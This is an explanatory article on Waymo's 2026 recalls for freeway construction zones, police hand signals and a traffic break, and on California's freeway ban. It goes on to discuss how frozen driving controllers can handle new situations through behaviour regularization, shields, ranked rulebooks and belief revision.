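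According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The filing does not name those hazards, but a car might, for example, move over to avoid a slow vehicle and treat the closed lane as free space. Because a closed lane is often the emptiest part of a freeway, a safety layer that checks only for collisions with detected vehicles might rate it as the best place to drive until the car reaches a worker or a parked lorry.

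When Waymo first filed the recall on 17 June, the description of the remedy in the NHTSA report was two general phrases about better software and extra operational protocols. The July version has more detail:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards.
- It slows the car when it detects that it may already be in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
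- Waymo's operation identifies planned closures better, and remote assistants can do more to help a car that has entered one.

Slowing down inside a zone helps even if the car has not recognised the closure in time. Waymo began letting its cars back onto freeways on 25 June, 37 days after restricting them for the second time.

### Closed lanes again in the autumn

The problem continued after the repair. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November recall filing, which lists at least eight more incidents by 6 November. Waymo updated its software that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that were coned off for construction.

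| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software; a car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 17 November | California announces the ban; Waymo pauses freeway driving in other states |
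| 19 November | Waymo files the recalls for closed lanes and hand signals |

Press accounts of these events are easy to confuse because two groups of three cars entered closed lanes within five days. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the US 101 closure to 5 November, so those three cars were presumably among the eight in the filing. Rivers dates the second group to 9 November. The reports also differ on the date of the recalls. Hogan says Waymo issued them on Friday, 20 November, but a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins said the company filed them on 19 November. Waymo announced them the next day.

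It is hard to tell how much the June repair helped. The count in the November recall begins on 1 October, more than three months after Waymo began to resume freeway driving. If there were no entries before then, the repair may have reduced them for a while, or the cars may have met fewer closures of the kind they handle badly. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. There were still at least 11 entries in under six weeks, so the repair did not remove the fault.

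The hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry will usually assume that the last signal still applies. A controller can do this only if it keeps the signal in memory, and it must also determine when the signal no longer applies. Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

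### The traffic break

On the same day, a Waymo encountered a traffic break, a police manoeuvre that has no permanent sign or road marking. One or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can work. Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but staying behind the patrol car, because an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

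The California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from northbound Interstate 280, near San Francisco. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes what followed:

1. The driverless car approached the line of stopped traffic near John Daly Boulevard and looked for a way round it.
2. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, then hesitated.
3. Several officers moved their cars to block it, and one swerved into the gap.
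4. The Waymo gave up and stayed in line with the other traffic.

Accounts differ on how much the car hesitated. Hogan writes that it tried to "blow right by" the police, while Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter describes the car as hesitant, which suggests that its planner was switching between plans, but a video taken from outside cannot confirm that. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so remote assistants had no warning from the police.

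In ordinary traffic, driving around a stationary obstacle through a clear gap is often correct. Here the gap was clear because the police were holding everyone back. A controller that detected every vehicle could still make this mistake if it treated the patrol cars as obstacles and not as an instruction to stay behind them.

### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited both the US 101 closure and the traffic break. The DMV's main reason was that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. A DMV spokesperson told reporters that "construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present"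 in these zones.

The ban applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo said that the incidents near the US 101 roadworks had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with state officials to resume freeway driving.

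Waymo also paused freeway driving elsewhere while it evaluated its performance. Its cars had used freeways in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

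### Were these situations outside the training data?

The filings describe what the cars did on the road but not what the training data contained or what each network output, so they do not show that any network was outside its training distribution. A car can enter a closed lane because its network was never trained on such a closure, but a badly chosen priority can cause the same behaviour in a familiar scene.

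Several details suggest that the cars didn't fail simply because the situations were unfamiliar. The school-bus fault began with a software change, while the buses stayed the same. The car at the flooded road had detected the water. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls construction a daily feature of American freeways and argues that a service that can't reliably detect cones and closure signs was not ready for freeways. However, a situation that is common on the road can still be rare in the training data. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, though it may have collected freeway recordings long before that.

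The construction-zone repair doesn't settle the question either, because Waymo improved recognition and changed priorities in the same update. To separate the two, its engineers could replay the sensor recordings through the old software and find the first step that went wrong. If perception missed the cones, they could search the training data for similar layouts, add examples, and test whether that alone fixed the fault. If perception labelled the cones correctly but the planner still chose the closed lane, more pictures of cones would probably not help.

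### Keeping the cars away from the danger

When Waymo has no repair ready, it often narrows the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the cars may drive. It did this on the day of the flood incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding. It restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents in April and May, and stopped it altogether in November. California's ban also narrows the ODD, through a permit condition.

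The main advantage of closing a road on the map is speed, because the operator doesn't have to retrain any network. The restriction also works even if nobody yet understands the fault. For example, a car kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. The learned controller doesn't change, so earlier test results for the remaining roads still apply.

Narrowing a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may drive, leaves the fault in place. The fault can reappear when the restriction ends, so a narrower ODD is normally an interim measure. In its letter on the flood recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one.

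Narrowing the ODD also works only if someone can predict where or when the danger will occur. Floods can be forecast, and road agencies can publish planned closures. Debris on the freeway is unpredictable, so the only sure way to avoid traffic breaks there is to stay off freeways entirely. Officers may direct traffic at almost any junction, and avoiding all such junctions would mean suspending the service. School buses are an intermediate case because they run at predictable times. Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at certain times, as the letter about the Austin incidents had requested. In the recall, Waymo updated its software but did not restrict its operating hours.

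Limits on where a robotaxi may drive can also fail. Hogan asks what the car should do if police direct it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. It would have to disobey either the officer or its own restriction, and obeying the officer would mean driving on a highway before its operator considered it ready.

### How a good average can hide repeated failures

Waymo's overall crash record is good despite these recalls. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Rivers cites a Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Both comparisons are Waymo's own and depend on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic, but the 82% figure could be off by a lot and Waymo would still have fewer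 injury crashes.

An average can stay low despite a very high crash rate in rare situations. If q is the share of miles in unusual situations, r_u the crash rate there and r_o the rate in ordinary driving, the overall rate is

R = (1 − q)·r_o + q·r_u

Suppose one mile in 10,000 is unusual. The crash rates below are invented, but give the robotaxi the same 82% advantage overall.

| Driving | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
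|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.99% | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Unusual | 0.01% | 2.00 | 100.00 |
| Overall | 100% | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Over 270 million miles, this robotaxi would have about 49 injury crashes, while human drivers would have 270. Only three of the robotaxi's crashes would happen in unusual situations, even though it is 50 times as dangerous as a human in them. Replacing the human drivers would prevent about 220 injury crashes, and keeping the robotaxi out of unusual situations would prevent up to three more.

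Most of the failures in the recalls don't enter the injury statistics, because nobody was hurt. A car that drives past a worker at speed without hurting anyone counts the same as one that stays in its lane. None of the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes ended in a collision, but that is only weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. This calculation also assumes the entries were independent, but the three on 9 November may have involved the same closure.

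An average over all roads is also weak evidence about freeway safety. Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about eight months by the end of the period it analyzed, so most of the 270 million miles were presumably driven on other roads. A regulator can therefore accept the 82% figure and still ban driverless freeway trips.

Repeated failures also become more visible as a fleet grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to more cities. The number of cars in Waymo's recalls rose 18%, from 3,791 in May to 4,488 in November. If each car drives as far as before, the rate of a given failure has to fall by about 16% to keep the number of incidents the same.

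## Can a controller act in a new situation without contradicting what is already known?

A controller can avoid contradicting what is already known, but that requirement usually leaves it several possible actions, some of which may be disastrous. For a self-driving car, the requirement can mean matching past examples of good driving, obeying traffic law and the laws of physics, or no longer acting on a belief once its sensors have shown the belief to be false. A car can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it crosses a solid line to get around a fallen tree, it may be doing what the drivers in its recordings did, but it breaks a traffic rule.

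### Doing the same thing in a new situation

Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), a theory set out in a series of online posts, defines intelligence as agreement with examples. According to *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI . 1*, an agent should follow past examples of right behaviour. The post compares this to common law, where courts follow precedents. It argues that any goal written into a machine captures only part of what made the earlier actions right, so a machine that pursues the goal may go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

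An earlier paper, *Beyond Rewards and Values*, bases the idea on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count for more. ACI uses this method to learn possible policies from the examples, then acts according to how probable each policy is. If A is a record of right actions and B is a possible continuation, the probability that B is right equals the probability that B comes after A. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so a real controller could only approximate it.

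The introductory post asks what "behave in the same way" means and leaves the answer to later posts. The toy lane-keeper shows why the question is hard. In the recordings, the expert kept the car in the centre of the painted lane, which was also the centre of the space open to traffic. When roadworks close the right-hand side of the lane, the two centres are half a metre apart, and "the same way" could mean keeping to either one. A judge can read the reasons given for an earlier decision, but the recordings contain only what the expert did, so they don't show which centre the expert was following.

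### Staying close to the demonstrations

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without new trials. Designers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a common form:

max_π E_{a∼π}[Q(s, a)] − τ·D_KL(π(s) ‖ π_D(s))

Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward after action a in situation s, π_D is the policy that produced the recordings, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

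D_KL(π ‖ π_D) = Σ_a π(a)·ln[π(a)/π_D(a)]

The penalty is zero when π and π_D are the same and large when π often chooses actions that π_D rarely chose. The best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to π_D(a)·exp(Q(a)/τ). Suppose drivers braked in 90% of similar situations and accelerated in 10%, and Q is 1 for braking and 3 for accelerating. The learned policy then accelerates 45% of the time with τ = 1, but only 12% of the time with τ = 10.

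The penalty depends on the order of the two policies in the formula. As *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the reverse order, D_KL(π_D ‖ π), penalizes a policy for neglecting actions that the reference policy often took. It does little to discourage new actions. A policy that gave a 1% probability to an action no expert ever took could have a penalty of only about 0.01.

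Designers can also choose where to apply the penalty. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes adding it to estimates of future reward or only to the choice of action. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to every refinement step of a diffusion policy.

According to the 2023 paper, the main limitation is that the recordings must come from an expert or near-expert. Staying close to the expert's policy also does not guarantee similar results. *BRAC+* (2021) shows that the expected rewards of two policies can differ by any amount even when their KL divergence is small. For example, suppose the expert makes a fatal steering mistake once in a million decisions and the learned policy makes one once in a thousand. Their divergence is about 0.006, roughly that between a fair coin and one that lands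 heads 55% of the time. At ten decisions a second, the expert has a 0.06% chance of crashing within a minute, and the learned policy has a 45% chance.

### Different policies can fit every recording

Even perfect agreement with a perfect expert does not settle what to do outside the recordings. Consider lane-keepers of the form

u = −0.1·x + c·max(0, x − 0.5)

where c is any constant. The last term is zero at every offset up to 0.5 m, so all these lane-keepers match the expert exactly on the recordings. At 2 m to the right, the command is −0.2 + 1.5c metres. With c = 0, the car moves 20 cm left, back towards the centre. With c = 0.2, it moves 10 cm further right. Some value of c fits any command one likes.

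A closeness penalty can't be used to choose between them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) defines the demonstrated policy as the distribution of actions in the states underlying the data set, and none of those states are near 2 m. A designer could train another network to estimate what the expert would have done there, but it would learn from only the same recordings, so the penalty would keep the controller's guess close to that network's guess.

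Solomonoff induction favours the policy with c = 0. If the extra term makes a program 20 bits longer, the policy with c = 0.2 gets about a millionth as much weight. That seems sensible, but it comes from a preference for short programs, not from the examples. Program length also depends on the programming language. More data usually makes the choice of language unimportant, but no number of recordings within 0.5 m of the centre would help here, because both policies predict them equally well.

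The simplest policy may also be wrong. A car that is 2 m off-centre has probably left its lane, and if another car has moved into the space it left, steering straight back will cause a crash.

### Building knowledge into a network

Since the recordings don't determine the action, designers can add knowledge from other sources. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, distinguish soft constraints, which are extra terms in the training loss, from hard constraints, which are part of the network's structure. A soft constraint has the form

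L = L_data + λ·L_rule

where L_rule measures how badly the network breaks a rule and λ sets how much that matters. For the lane-keeper, L_rule could penalize any command that moves the car further from the centre. The designer can compute it at offsets up to 3 m without an expert, because it needs no correct answer. It would penalize the policy that steers right at 2 m, but it would treat 1 cm left and 50 cm left as equally good.

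A hard constraint could be

u = −x·σ(h(x))

where h is any network and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Whatever the weights are, the car moves part of the way back and never past the centre. A soft constraint gives no such guarantee, because training may accept a small violation in exchange for a better fit to the recordings.

Both versions assume that the centre of the lane is the right place for the car. In the roadworks example, the hard constraint would guarantee that the car steers towards the closed side.

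Engineers can also check a finished network. One approach that Wörmann and colleagues describe is to negate the requirement and have a program search for an input that satisfies the negation. If there is none, the network always meets the requirement. To make the search feasible, some methods replace each ReLU unit by straight-line limits. If the unit's input z lies between l and m, with l below zero and m above it, its output y satisfies

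y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ m·(z − l)/(m − l)

With l = −1 and m = 1, an input of 0 gives a true output of 0, but the limits allow any output from 0 to 0.5. A proof that uses these limits is valid, but the method may fail to prove a true statement because the limits include outputs that the network can't produce.

There is some evidence that adding knowledge to a network helps. A survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describes traffic-sign networks trained with rules about shape and colour. These networks resisted adversarial images much better than ordinary networks did, and performed about as well on normal images. In another project, logical constraints improved a standard measure of detection accuracy by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the data had labels.

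A rule can also give an answer for a combination that training never covered. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains a driving model with rules based on UK traffic law. One rule multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. If the base is 50 m and the factors are 1.5 for a wet road and 2 for fog, the distance in fog is 100 m whether the road is wet or dry. That is probably not cautious enough for fog on a wet road.

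### Shields

A shield checks each action while the machine is running and replaces any that would lead to a broken rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a rule and a rough model of how the world can respond. They treat the problem as a game in which the world may make any move the model allows. An action is safe if the controller can still keep the rule afterwards, whichever of those moves the world makes.

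One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off at most 1, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

One version of shielding works on a policy that no longer changes, so it suits frozen controllers. The controller can rank its actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the controller as a black box, so the engineer doesn't need access to its weights.

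### An officer at a red light

Alshiekh and colleagues list never running a red light among the rules a car could enforce. Suppose the lights at a junction are stuck on red and a police officer waves cars through. In temporal logic, a language for rules about what must happen over time, the two rules are

G(red → ¬cross)

G(waved → cross)

G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". When the light is red and the officer is waving, every action breaks one of the two rules. No shield can enforce both unless its model of the world leaves out this situation.

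*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) resolves such conflicts by ranking the rules. Each rule scores an outcome by how badly the outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, y breaks a higher-ranked rule more badly than x does.

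| Action | Endangers a person | Disobeys the officer | Crosses on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The car crosses if obeying the officer ranks above obeying the light, and waits if the light ranks higher. If a pedestrian is still on the crossing and safety ranks first, the car waits regardless of how the other two rank.

With this method, a car always has a least bad option, even when it can't obey every rule. Censi and colleagues therefore prefer scores that measure the size of a violation. For example, if a speed-limit rule is scored by the time spent above the limit, a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible.

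In one simulation, a crash was unavoidable. When all crashes were ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit a vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When crashes that were its own fault were ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way.

### The ranking is prior knowledge too

The two rules at the junction don't include a ranking, and recordings without officers fit either order, so someone has to supply it. Learner drivers are taught it in lessons such as ikorkort.nu's *In what order should traffic instructions be followed?*, which puts a police officer's signal first, then traffic lights, road signs and general rules. An engineer could instead write the same knowledge as an exception, such as "never cross on red unless an officer waves you through". Manas and colleagues describe a system with layers of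 exceptions, one of which allows a car to cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle.

Large models don't reliably apply such rankings. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about simulated traffic scenes. Their ranking puts pedestrian safety first, followed by making way for emergency vehicles, obeying on-site commands and obeying traffic lights. The best model answered 87% of questions about single rules correctly, but only 44% when rules conflicted. Guessing would have scored 25%, and human drivers scored above 98%. When written descriptions replaced the images, the best score on conflicts was still only 47%, so poor vision was not the main problem.

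Step-by-step prompting and passages from official rule books raised one smaller model's score on conflicts from 35% to 41%. Further training on the benchmark's own questions raised it to 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A complete rulebook would also be long. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their cars and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules. At least two, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no driving could break, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded path.

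Rules that look precise may rest on someone's interpretation. German law requires a "sufficient" distance to the car in front. Manas and colleagues report that one team made this precise with the rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 108 km/h that gives 54 m, but the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gave 79 m at the same speed in the earlier example.

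A strict ranking is also awkward when outcomes are uncertain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a car approaching pedestrians on a pavement who might step into the road. The car's rules cover collisions, lane keeping, traffic flow and comfort. If the car compared expected harm first and used the other rules only to break ties, even a one-in-a-billion reduction in collision risk would outweigh any delay, and the car might crawl past every pavement. A designer can avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold, but must then choose the threshold.

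Engineers can learn a ranking of rules from people's judgements. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts with a default order and swaps the priorities of groups of rules to match human preferences between recorded paths. It notes that different driving scenarios may need different rankings. A ranking fitted to preferences in familiar scenes may therefore be wrong in an unfamiliar one, and the preferences already collected can't show whether it is wrong there.

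Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers alone, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. Countries may still set different priorities. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) aimed to make traffic rules uniform, but turning right on red is still legal in most US states and illegal in some countries. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts UK and US rules into four priority levels according to how binding they are.

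### Beliefs that the evidence refutes

A frozen controller can revise an estimate that it holds in memory, but not what its weights encode. In the Bayesian description that Wörmann and colleagues give, training data D determine how probable different weights θ are:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ)·p(θ) / p(D)

After release, D stops growing. New observations o_t can change only the memory h_t:

h_t = F_θ(h_{t−1}, o_t)

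u_t = π_θ(h_t)

The frozen weights determine both how the memory changes and how the controller acts on it, but the controller can still do a good deal of reasoning. Wörmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dasgupta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on many small problems with hidden causes. In each problem, the agent gathered information and then answered questions about cause and effect, and it could do this even in new situations.

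The controller has more trouble when training did not prepare it for the true explanation. Suppose the lane-keeper's memory holds the probabilities that the road is dry and that it is icy, both starting at 50%. The car is 30 cm too far right, and the lane-keeper commands a move of 3 cm to the left. The car should move 3 cm left on a dry road and 1.5 cm left on ice. The road is dry, but a steady crosswind pushes the car 4 cm right at every step, so it moves 1 cm right.

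If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, this movement is about 130 times as likely on ice as on a dry road, and the controller assigns ice a probability of 99%. Neither explanation is right, but their probabilities must add up to 100%, so the one that fits the movement better gets nearly all the probability.

The controller then doubles its commands, as it should on ice, and the car settles 20 cm from the centre. As the car settles, its movement keeps differing from the prediction for ice by up to 2 cm, always in the same direction, whereas random errors would vary in direction. A monitor that tested how well the best explanation fits, and not only which one fits best, could detect this and start a fallback, but it could not add wind to the list of explanations.

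A shield depends on its model of the world in a similar way. Suppose the valve in the water tank lets in 4 litres a second, when the model assumes at most 2. The shield allows the valve to open when the tank holds 93 litres, and one second later the tank holds 97, which refutes the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count such cases as wins for the controller, because the shield only has to work in worlds that fit its model. From then on the shield lets every action through, and if the valve stays open for the full three seconds, the tank overflows. Designers could use a reading that refutes the model to trigger an alarm.

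Engineers can also store changeable facts outside the weights. Manas and colleagues describe systems that look up local traffic rules in a database, so a car could follow new rules after crossing a border without changing its decision-making software. Waymo's markings for blacked-out areas work similarly. This approach works only if the controller can already use the new entry. A network trained without a "road flooded" entry may not respond to one.

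The evidence must also reach the part of the system that acts. In the Cruise crash, a camera showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not use this to correct its estimate of where she was.

### Is avoiding contradiction necessary or sufficient?

A controller can agree with every past example and still act badly, as the lane-keeper does when it steers outward at 2 m. Agreement isn't necessary for acting well either, because a car may need to do something no expert did, such as follow a new path on a road with an unusual shape.

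Obeying every traffic rule can't be necessary, because it is impossible at the officer's red light. Wörmann and colleagues give another example, a driver who crosses a red light to make way for an ambulance. They consider it common sense to know when to relax a rule, and say that recognising such situations requires general intelligence. Obeying every rule is not sufficient either, since the rulebook may not contain the rule that matters.

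Physical facts differ from rules because a car can break a speed limit but can't stop in less distance than its tyres allow. A controller can't fully carry out a plan that contradicts physics. But a car that attempts an impossible stop may brake as hard as it can, which could be the best action available.

Dropping refuted beliefs comes closest to being necessary, but a false belief can still help by luck. In the crosswind, the lane-keeper would have settled 40 cm from the centre if it had kept believing the road was dry. Its false belief that the road was icy halved that distance. Dropping refuted beliefs is also not sufficient, because evidence can refute a belief about the tyres or the wind but not a policy's choice of where to go. For example, a car that steers outward and moves outward observes nothing that contradicts its beliefs.

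A controller therefore needs some way to choose among the actions that don't contradict what is already known, such as a preference for the simplest rule or the least bad worst case. Engineers can't deduce the right preference from the recordings, but they can test which preference a network has before they freeze it. For the lane-keeper, they could place a simulated car 2 m off-centre and see which way the network steers.
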